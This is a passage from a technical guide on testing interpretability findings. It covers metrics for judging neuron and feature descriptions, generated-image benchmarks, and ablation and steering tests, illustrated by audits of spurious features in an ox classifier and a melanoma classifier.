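1. **Write down the description to test.** It may differ from the query. If the top hit for "person" seems to respond to headscarves, the description to test is "headscarf".
2. **Use fresh pictures.** The easiest way to get them is to split the dataset before building the index.
3. **Include pictures with and without the concept.** For "watermark", the second group should include near misses such as fences, shop signs and captions.
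4. **Label the pictures without looking at the activations.** Someone who knows that a picture activates the component strongly is more likely to see a faint watermark in it.
5. **Record the activation on every picture,** including weak and zero activations. If the search found a transformer neuron through its lowest activations, reverse the sign first.
6. **Compute a metric that falls for both kinds of error,** a description that is too broad and one that is too narrow.
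7. **Repeat this for rival descriptions and for some components from further down the ranking.** A score of 0.4 is more convincing if the alternatives score 0.1.

The same steps work for language models, but the user has to decide whether to label whole texts or single tokens.

Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, NeuronEval, reduces such tests to comparing two lists, one of the component's activation on each input and one of the probability that each input contains the concept. Almost all the tests from 19 earlier studies fit this pattern, though some used human raters and others used labelled datasets or generated pictures. The studies differed most in how they compared the lists, and many of their metrics can give a wrong description a perfect score.

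### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues work through their example of a pet neuron, mentioned earlier, with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three and not on the others, so the correct description is "pet". If $A$ is the set of pictures that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that show the concept, three common metrics are

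$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union.

| Description | Pictures that show it | Of these, pictures that activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
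| animal | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only IoU singles out "pet". Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores because every dog and every cat activates it.

Recall here means the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. Many readers will expect this share to be called precision, which is its usual name when the neuron is treated as a detector for pets. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will activate, which swaps the two names. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and that other papers make the opposite one. For example, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), by the same three researchers, calls this share precision. Anyone comparing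 published figures should therefore check which formula each paper uses.

Looking through a component's top examples measures only recall, which is why it can't rule out a description that is too broad.

A test also needs pictures without the concept. In this example, correlation, another common metric, is undefined for "animal" because all six pictures show an animal. To test whether the neuron responds to animals in general, a user has to add pictures of other things, such as cars and furniture.

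### Comparing 18 metrics

To find which metrics have these blind spots, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with a suitable description and corrupted the concept labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of labeled inputs by adding the label to inputs that lacked it, as if the description were too broad. A useful metric's score should fall in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments on vision and language models and in simulations.

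Suppose an ideal neuron activates at 1 on the 50 pictures out of 50,000 that show a concept, and at 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, this neuron scores 1 on every metric in the table. The first two columns show its score after the labels change, and the next two show the share of real neurons whose score fell. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below.

| Metric | Ideal neuron, half the labels missing | Ideal neuron, twice as many labels | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Known-function score |
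|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
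| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because $F_1=2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over every cut-off. AUC is the probability that an activating input has a higher concept score than a non-activating one. Inverse AUC is the probability that an input with the concept activates the component more strongly than an input without it. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

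Only the first five metrics passed. Eleven failed, and the other two had inconclusive results. Most of the failures happened because most concepts are rare. Accuracy counts the pictures that neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, and the example has so many of these that 50 wrong labels barely change the result. When a concept appears in more than about 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test. Sparse-autoencoder features activate rarely by design, so the choice of metric matters especially for them.

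Randomly changed labels might not resemble real descriptions well, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories, replacing a concept with a broader or narrower one from the WordNet dictionary. The same five metrics passed these tests too.

A poor choice of test inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. Language-model studies often mix top-activating examples with random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell in the extra-labels test for only 60% of neurons, down from nearly 100%. Such a sample contains too many strong activations, so correlation behaves much like recall.

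Passing both tests doesn't prove that a metric is good, so the last column of the table reports how well each metric recognised correct descriptions of neurons with a known function, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet category. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a description. A result of 1 means that all the correct pairs scored higher than all the incorrect ones, and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.877, while recall got only 0.672. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons, and the researchers warn that hidden neurons may behave differently.

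Correlation is the best default metric. Cosine similarity did almost as well, but it depends on a component's average activation, which is often meaningless. In one experiment, adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's known-function score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other metrics unchanged. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 0.99 and 0.01.) F1 and IoU are easier to explain, but they require a cut-off for what counts as active, and a cut-off that suits every component is hard to find.

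### How many pictures to label

Labelling a whole dataset by hand is expensive, but F1 and IoU need only two samples. The user labels a random selection of the pictures that activate the component, from weak to strong, to estimate recall. Then the user runs a separate set of pictures known to show the concept through the network, to estimate precision. Suppose 80 of 100 activating pictures show a watermark, and 60 of 100 watermarked pictures activate the component. F1 is then

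$$\frac{2\times0.8\times0.6}{0.8+0.6}\approx0.69$$

and IoU is 0.52. The watermarked pictures should resemble those in the dataset, since a component that responds to faint grey watermarks may ignore bright red ones.

Yan and colleagues calculate how far such estimates can be from the truth. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error in a simple proportion is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

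where $m$ is the number of pictures the proportion is based on. At 95% confidence, the limit is 0.25 for 30 pictures, 0.14 for 100 and 0.06 for 500. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. When a user tests several hits and keeps the best, the limit needs a Bonferroni correction. For ten hits and 100 pictures, it rises from 0.14 to 0.17.

A large dataset is less informative than it seems if few of its pictures show the concept. For inverse AUC, which Yan and colleagues call AUROC, $m$ in the formula becomes $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\rho$ is the share that show the concept. With 10,000 pictures, the limit is 0.03 if half of them show the concept and 0.43 if only ten do. Adding more pictures without the concept would hardly lower the limit.

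A precise estimate can also be useless. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy took the fewest samples to estimate of the five metrics they compared. In one simulation, the concept appears in 1 of every 1,000 pictures, and the neuron activates on 90% of those pictures and 5% of all pictures. Its accuracy is 95%, even though fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate it show the concept.

Human raters also make errors. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show the concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others.

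A majority vote among raters can be unreliable when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures and raters make independent errors, Bayes' rule gives a picture only a 6% chance of showing the concept when two of three raters say it does, and a 75% chance when all three do. The researchers used these probabilities instead of votes, which cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

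They saved more by choosing which pictures to show. Getting three ratings for every picture in the dataset would have cost about $600 for each description of each neuron. They used the neuron's activation and a rough automatic estimate of the concept to choose mostly pictures whose labels were likely to affect the correlation. They then weighted each picture by the inverse of its chance of selection to avoid the bias of top-and-random samples. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

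### CoSy: testing with generated pictures

An image generator can supply pictures of almost any concept without labelling. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use one to test written descriptions of neurons in three steps:

1. Generate pictures from the description, such as 50 close-ups of submarines.
2. Record the neuron's activation on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
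3. Compare the two sets of activations.

For the comparison, CoSy uses two scores. If $G$ is the set of activations on generated pictures and $N$ the set on control pictures, they are

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } g>n}{|G|\,|N|}\qquad \text{MAD}=\frac{\bar G-\bar N}{\text{standard deviation of } N}$$

The pairs combine every $g$ in $G$ with every $n$ in $N$. CoSy's AUC is what NeuronEval calls inverse AUC, and MAD is the mean activation difference, scaled to make neurons easier to compare.

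Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct category names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names, so CoSy can distinguish a correct description from a random one. Distinguishing a correct description from a similar but wrong one is harder. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same category, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

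They then compared labelling methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT, which picks the label with the highest AUC on a labelled dataset, scored 0.73 to 0.96, but a test that uses AUC may favour it. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect did better for five of the six networks. MILAN, which trains a small network to write descriptions, had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.65, but some of its descriptions, such as "white areas", are difficult to draw. A low score can mean that the generator failed, so the user should look at the pictures before rejecting a hit.

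### The SemanticLens label score

Dreyer and colleagues adapted CoSy for the 0-to-1 label score behind their comparisons of index settings. For each label $t$ in a list, they generated 40 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and calculated component $k$'s average activation on them, $\bar a_k(t)$. The score is

$$\phi(k,t)=\frac{\bar a_k(t)-\min_s \bar a_k(s)}{\max_s \bar a_k(s)-\min_s \bar a_k(s)}$$

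where $s$ runs over all the labels in the list. If a neuron's average activation is 8 for "lettering", 6 for "watermark" and 2 for its weakest label, and no label exceeds 8, "watermark" scores 0.67. Some label always scores 1, even if the list contains nothing that fits the neuron.

The benchmark covered the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of five classifiers. It used labels from ImageNet, Broden and Paco. The table averages the published scores over the two ResNets and the three VGG networks.

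| Networks and labels | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| ResNets, Broden | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| ResNets, Paco | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| VGGs, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| VGGs, Broden | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| VGGs, Paco | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Averaged over all fifteen combinations of network and label set, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.58, SemanticLens 0.54 and INVERT 0.51. Dreyer and colleagues call the methods comparable, which is fair for the ResNets. On the VGG networks, however, SemanticLens scored below both other methods in all six comparisons with ImageNet and Broden labels. Someone searching a VGG network should therefore test more of the hits or also run CLIP-Dissect.

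The random labels matter in the table because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every layer. In the first two blocks of ResNet50v2, random labels scored about 0.5 with all three label sets, and SemanticLens labels were only slightly better.

The researchers say that neurons in these blocks respond about equally to every label, and that the small gap between the largest and smallest response inflates the score. The size of the gap can't be the whole reason, since dividing every response by ten shrinks the gap but leaves $\phi$ unchanged. The average score depends on where most labels fall between the two extremes. In the last block, a neuron might respond strongly to a few labels and hardly at all to the others, so a random label usually scores near 0. In the early blocks, the real differences may be so small that chance differences between the sets of 40 pictures determine the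 order. Scores would then spread fairly evenly on both sides of the middle, with an average near 0.5.

### Why generated pictures favour narrow descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues object that tests with generated pictures can't penalise a description for being too narrow. These tests count pictures generated from the description as examples of the concept and control pictures as examples without it, but some control pictures may show the concept too. The missing-labels test creates the same kind of unlabelled examples. AUC and MAD are popular for tests with generated pictures because missing labels barely affect their scores, but for the same reason they can't detect a description that is too narrow.

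Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and that 12% of the control pictures show dogs, roughly as in ImageNet. Generated pictures of Labradors activate the neuron more than the 88% of control pictures without dogs, and as much as the rest. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

$$0.88+0.5\times0.12=0.94$$

Generated pictures of many different breeds also give 0.94, so the test doesn't distinguish "Labrador" from "dog". With correct labels for the control pictures, IoU would be 1.00 for "dog" and less than 0.01 for "Labrador", because Labradors are only one of ImageNet's thousand categories.

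Average activation makes the bias worse. A neuron's average response to dogs is a weighted average of its responses to the different breeds, so some breed must score at least as high as "dog". If the neuron responds even slightly more to Labradors than to other dogs, "Labrador" gets the better score. The same reasoning applies to the SemanticLens label score. With either score, some narrower label scores higher than the broad one whenever the neuron responds more strongly to some of the things the broad label covers than to others.

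Oikarinen and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Use generated pictures only for precision,** and estimate recall from real pictures that activate the component. The two combine into F1, as in the watermark example. "Labrador" would then have high precision but low recall, since most of the activating pictures show other breeds.
- **Have another model label every picture,** including the control pictures. The dogs in the control set then count as dogs, though the result depends on how well that model recognises the concept.
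- **Combine metrics with opposite weaknesses.** The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed the simulated versions of both tests, although the researchers want a more thorough study before anyone relies on it.

The first remedy suits component search best. It takes one set of generated pictures and perhaps a hundred hand-made labels for each hit.

### LINE: testing rival descriptions in a loop

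A user who tests only the original query may never think of the description that fits better. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, automate the search for rivals. Their program starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
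2. An image generator draws five pictures of it.
3. The network under study processes the pictures.
4. The neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that summarises the three highest-scoring ones, and the program scores that too. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one neuron, the scoreboard started with "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop later produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than those and higher than the summary, "table-based exercise".

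The language model proposed the highest-scoring label for 25% of neurons on average. For the rest, none of its proposals scored higher than the best ImageNet category on the original scoreboard.

The researchers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). DnD captions crops of a neuron's top pictures and has a language model summarise the captions. The researchers note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all of NeuronEval's tests, and that LINE might benefit because it uses generated pictures itself. They therefore added a test on real pictures, which measures how well a neuron's activations correlate with the similarity between each picture and the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model like CLIP. A bug in DnD's original code affects its results for the two vision transformers, so the table also gives averages over the four ResNets alone.

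| Test | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all six networks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MAD, all six networks | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| Correlation, all six networks | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| AUC, ResNets only | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, ResNets only | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |

LINE is clearly ahead on generated pictures, but DnD does slightly better on real ones once the networks affected by the bug are left out. Part of LINE's lead therefore probably comes from testing on generated pictures. Another experiment also suggests this. When the researchers gave LINE a different image generator from the one used in the CoSy test, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlations hardly changed.

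All the correlations are very low. (The paper lists them in units of 0.1, so its 0.47 for LINE means 0.047.) A single short label predicts little of how these neurons respond across a whole dataset, even when its AUC is 0.95. Errors in SigLIP's similarities may explain some of the low correlations, but they are still a good reason not to treat a high AUC as proof of a good description.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove only the object named in the label. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the matching neurons almost to zero. This is a useful check on a hit because it leaves the background in place. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so the user has to inspect each edited picture.

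For component search, a user could put the query and its near misses on the starting scoreboard. If a component returned for "watermark" ends up scoring much higher on "chain-link fence", it is probably a false match. The loop may follow only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, so the user may also want to check the whole scoreboard for unrelated concepts with high scores. The loop also needs a generator that can draw the concept, which is a problem for medical and satellite images.

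### Testing the search itself

All of these benchmarks test whether a method chose a good label for a component, not whether a search chose a good component for a concept. Here is an invented example in which the labels are perfect and the search fails:

| Component | Similarity to "watermark" | Similarity to "lettering" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark neuron | 0.30 | 0.25 | watermark |
| Lettering neuron | 0.33 | 0.36 | lettering |

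Both neurons get the correct label, because each row's highest similarity is in the correct column. But a search for "watermark" returns the lettering neuron, which has the higher similarity in the "watermark" column. Subtracting a null query might fix this, but a labelling benchmark can't measure that benefit, for the reason given earlier.

The known-function experiment in NeuronEval comes closer to a test of search, because a metric has to score correct pairs above incorrect ones across different neurons. But it tested metrics that compare activations with concept labels, not searches that compare embeddings. The ProbeLog experiment did measure search, but its targets were the outputs of whole classifiers, not hidden components.

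A direct test of component search could work like this:

1. Choose 100 or so concepts from a dataset that already has labels, such as Broden, and set aside half the pictures for building the index.
2. Run the other half through the network, and calculate the correlation between every component's activations and every concept's labels.
3. Search the index for each concept, and look up the correlations of the components it returns.
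4. Add some concepts that the network is very unlikely to have learned, to see how often the search returns a convincing score for them.

The most informative result would be the difference in correlation between the best component in the network and the search's top hit. If the best component for "wheel" has a correlation of 0.60 and the top hit has 0.45, the search missed a better component. If the best has only 0.10, no search could have found a good one, so the concept is little use for judging the method. The results should also include how many of the top ten hits exceed a fixed correlation and, most important for an auditor looking for every watermark neuron, what share of all components above that level appear in the top ten.

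The component with the highest correlation among thousands will owe part of that correlation to chance, so the evaluator should choose it using one part of the test pictures and measure its correlation on another. The rest of the check takes little work, because the same labels can be used for every component and the network has to process each picture only once.

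## Checking that the model uses the component

A component can respond to a concept reliably and still have almost no effect on the output. This is easiest to see for a neuron just before the final layer of an image classifier. The final layer computes a logit for each category, a raw score that the network then turns into a probability. Apart from a constant, the logit for "ox" is a weighted sum of the activations $a_k$:

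$$z_{\text{ox}}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

Suppose two neurons both activate at 5 on pictures with palm trees. If their weights for "ox" are 0.4 and 0.01, the first adds 2.0 to the ox logit and the second adds 0.05. A search may rank them equally, and both may pass every test of what they respond to, but only the first makes palm trees count as substantial evidence for an ox.

Components in earlier layers have no single weight for an output, because many later calculations use their activations. The user has to test their effect instead. The table lists four kinds of test, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

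| Test | What the user does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Divides an output among the components that led to it | The component probably contributed to this output |
| Removing or damping | Lowers the component's activation and runs the rest of the network | The output depends on the component |
| Amplifying | Raises the activation, often on inputs without the concept | The component can push the output in a particular direction |
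| Changing the input | Adds the concept to an input, or takes it out | The unmodified network's output depends on the concept |

### Relevance scores

Concept relevance propagation, which SemanticLens uses to crop pictures, can also divide a category's logit among the components in the layer under study. Dreyer and colleagues express each component's share as a percentage and record its highest value on any test picture of the category.

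This covers every component at once, so it is useful for shortening a list of hits. But it is only an estimate, because it doesn't change anything in the network. For example, suppose an output equals 1 if either of two components is active. When both are active, dividing the relevance evenly gives each component 50%, yet switching off either one alone doesn't change the output.

### Removing or damping a component

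The usual test is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value and seeing how the output changes. Many people use zero, which makes sense for a neuron that is inactive when the concept is absent, but not for one that is always somewhat active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Adapted to a concept search, it compares two inputs that differ only in the concept. If $m$ is the midpoint of the component's two activations, $\Delta$ the activation without the concept minus the activation with it, and $v$ the replacement value, the dose is

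$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was with the concept present, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it would have had without the concept. If a neuron's activation is 10 with the concept and 0 without it, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1, as intended. If the activations are 10 and 6, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, a much larger change than removing the concept from the input would cause. Replacing its activation with a dataset average of 7 would be a dose of only −0.5. Two people could therefore "remove" the same neuron and get very different results, so a report of an ablation should state the replacement value. Damping the component in several steps is better still, because it shows how the output changes with each step.

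Ablation also needs a control, since damaging any part of a network can make it perform worse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that help it follow patterns set up in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label when a pair reappears among distracting words. The researchers picked features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them all at the last token before the answer. As a control, they removed the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and repeated this 20 times.

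The table shows the best and worst results for two tasks, using three types of autoencoder. The model answered every example correctly before the removal.

| Task | Autoencoder | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after control removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Trigger words | ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Copying a sequence | Matryoshka | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8% |
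| Copying a sequence | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, removing the selected features did more harm than removing the controls. This comparison is needed because removing controls also did harm. In one combination, removing 20 of them caused an average drop of 7.9 percentage points, so a drop of that size after removing selected features would be poor evidence that they matter more than the controls. The researchers also point out that removing a group doesn't show that every feature in it was necessary.

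A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activations only approximately, so replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones can change the output even if no feature is removed. Hoang and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in this experiment, so the removed features are the only difference.

### Amplifying a component

Steering means amplifying a component to change what a model produces. It gives stronger evidence than removal that the model uses the component, because its effect is more specific. Almost any damage to a model can lower the score of a correct answer, but it rarely makes a language model start writing about a particular topic, such as hair.

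*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 whose effect depended on the steering strength. At a low strength, steering did not visibly change how the model continued "She saw a". At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it repeated the word "hair" until the text ended.

The repetition shows the limits of this test. Strong amplification can push activations far outside the range that later layers normally receive, and how the network behaves there may be a poor guide to how it ordinarily behaves. A user should therefore try several strengths, read the outputs, and treat an effect that appears only when the text falls apart as weak evidence. Amplification may also work even when the model rarely uses the component that way, because the test forces the component to be active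 where it normally wouldn't be.

### Changing the input

The test closest to real use edits the pictures and leaves the network unchanged. The user adds palm trees to pictures without oxen, or removes them from pictures with oxen, and checks whether the ox logit changes. If it does, the classifier's output depends on palm trees or on something else the edit changed.

This doesn't show which component is responsible, since other neurons may also respond to palm trees. Holding the component fixed while changing the input answers that question. Let $z(x)$ be the ox logit for the original picture, $z(x^+)$ the logit after adding palm trees, and $z_k(x^+)$ the logit for the edited picture when component $k$ is held at its value for the original. The share of the effect that passes through the component is then roughly

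$$\frac{z(x^+)-z_k(x^+)}{z(x^+)-z(x)}$$

If adding palm trees raises the logit from 3.0 to 5.0, but only to 3.5 when the neuron is held fixed, about 75% of the effect passes through that neuron. The shares of several components needn't add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or cancel one another. This comparison tests in one experiment how the concept affects the output through the component.

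### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues combined search, relevance and changed inputs to check how ResNet50v2 recognises an ox. They began with two lists of text queries. The valid list described the animal, with entries such as "curved horns", "hooves" and "wide muzzle". The spurious list described things that often appear near an ox, such as "palm tree", "cart", "indian person", "mud" and "copyright watermark".

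Each neuron in the last feature layer got two alignment scores, one for its best match on the valid list and one for its best match on the spurious list. Ideally, every neuron that matters for "ox" would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. The researchers kept only neurons whose relevance was at least 2.8% on at least one ox picture.

The neurons that remained included some for horns and short, rough fur, but also some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which probably come from the photographs of farmers ploughing. Several of these neurons also matter for other categories. The "Indian person" neuron is highly relevant for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the palm tree neuron for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk".

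The researchers had already found the palm trees and the people by looking at the pictures for unlabelled neurons, and then added both to the spurious list, so the audit didn't discover them from text queries alone. Someone writing the list from scratch would probably have thought of carts and grass, but perhaps not of palm trees.

The relevance filter could also miss a real dependence that is spread across many neurons. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so an average neuron's share is about 0.05%, and the cut-off is more than 50 times that. If a hundred neurons each contributed 1% of the ox logit, they would account for all of it, but none would pass the filter. ResNet50v2 seems to suit the filter, because its most relevant neuron reached a share of 60.8% on one picture, compared with a highest share of 8.0% in VGG-16.

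To see how the whole network behaved, the researchers then used Stable Diffusion to make pictures with spurious elements, and compared the ox logits of these pictures with those of real ox pictures. They summarised the comparison as an AUC, which here is the probability that a random real ox picture has a higher ox logit than a random generated picture.

The classifier's AUC stayed above 0.98 when the pictures showed only an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five categories for more than half of the pictures. An auditor who tested the elements only one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

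An image generator prompted for someone pulling a cart may also draw an ox, since carts and oxen often appear together in its training pictures. Anyone who repeats this test should inspect the generated pictures and discard those with an animal in them. Generated pictures of unrelated scenes would also make a useful baseline.

A comparison with VGG-16 helps connect the result to the neurons. The search had found cart and savanna neurons in both networks, but palm tree neurons only in ResNet50v2. With a savanna in the background, both networks had an AUC below 0.9. With palm trees instead, ResNet50v2 was affected much more than VGG-16, as expected from the search. This is encouraging, but the two networks also differ in many other ways. Holding the palm tree neurons fixed while adding palm trees would be a more direct test.

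### Spurious neurons in 26 other categories

Dreyer and colleagues then wrote lists of valid concepts for 26 more ImageNet categories and examined the most relevant neurons for each. In every category, some of these neurons responded to something other than the object, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The network uses its dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which is the fairness problem that the earlier search for "person" suggested.

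The lists included some backgrounds as valid descriptions, such as "running through snow" for "red fox" and "open water view" for "pier". But each list had only about 15 short descriptions, and a neuron can match none of them because the list is incomplete or because the neuron is polysemantic. A low valid score is therefore a reason to look at a neuron's pictures, but it doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. The evidence for these categories is also weaker than for "ox", because relevance doesn't measure how much the answers would change if the snow or the child were missing.

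### The melanoma audit

A network that relies on surroundings could do more harm when diagnosing cancer than when sorting animals. Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to separate melanoma from other skin conditions, and based their queries on the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving). These queries included "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil", "large lesion" and "crusty surface". Other queries described harmless moles and further skin diseases. They also included queries for spurious features (hair, rulers, plasters, red skin and pen marks), most of which earlier studies had reported as problems.

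The search found neurons for valid signs, such as irregular streaks, and the spurious neurons for scales, plasters and red skin mentioned earlier. Relevance scores showed that the network used the spurious ones. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "other", while scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. The test set had no melanoma pictures with plasters or red skin, so a network trained on similar data could easily learn that both mean "not melanoma".

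The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they pruned the network by permanently switching off the 40 of the 512 neurons in its penultimate layer that they had labelled as spurious. In the other, they retrained the network after changing its training data. They used the pictures that most activated those neurons to find and discard training pictures with these artefacts, and pasted hand-made artefacts onto the remaining pictures at random so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

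Both repairs improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts. The researchers report that accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but they don't give separate figures for the two methods in the main text. The gain is small, since it would be about six pictures if about 18% of the 2,533 test pictures showed melanoma, as in the full dataset.

The researchers tested whether the network still relied on the artefacts by adding them to clean test pictures. They pasted in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs, and imitated red skin by laying a pinkish-red colour over the whole picture at 30% strength. Pruning only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts. On reddened pictures without melanoma, the pruned network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced the effect of all three artefacts, though it didn't remove it completely.

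| | Pruning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | 40 of 512 neurons switched off | All weights, using cleaned and altered training pictures |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | Improves | Improves |
| Sensitivity to added artefacts | Falls slightly | Falls strongly |
| Cost | Almost none | A new training run |

The hits responded to the artefacts and had high relevance, but they were only part of the mechanism. Other neurons in the same layer probably also responded to redness, but too weakly to receive the label or as part of something else. The researchers had even trained the network with the activation penalty described earlier, which should have made pruning easier.

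Red skin counted towards "other", so reddening a picture without melanoma should have made the correct answer more likely. Instead, accuracy on those pictures fell. A colour laid over the whole picture also changes the colour of the lesion, which may have activated neurons for variegated or unusual colours and pushed the model towards melanoma. If so, the largest failure in the test didn't come from the red-skin neurons, and pruning them could not have fixed it.

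This is a reason to use hits to find problem data rather than to choose parts to delete. The retraining worked because the neurons led the researchers to the problem pictures, which didn't require finding every neuron involved. It is also a reason to test any repair on changed inputs, since accuracy on clean pictures alone would have made pruning look like a success.

### Input features and output features

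In language models, a feature that responds to a concept may differ from one that makes the model write about it. Arad and colleagues measured both properties. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures what happens when a program strongly amplifies the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". If the best-ranked token from the list has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the program calculates

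$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

with and without the amplification. The output score is the difference.

The test covered 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Both scores were low in the middle layers.

The hair feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it never produced sensible text about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. So the model uses this feature to predict what follows "primary" rather than to write the word itself, which shows that a feature with a low output score can still be in use.

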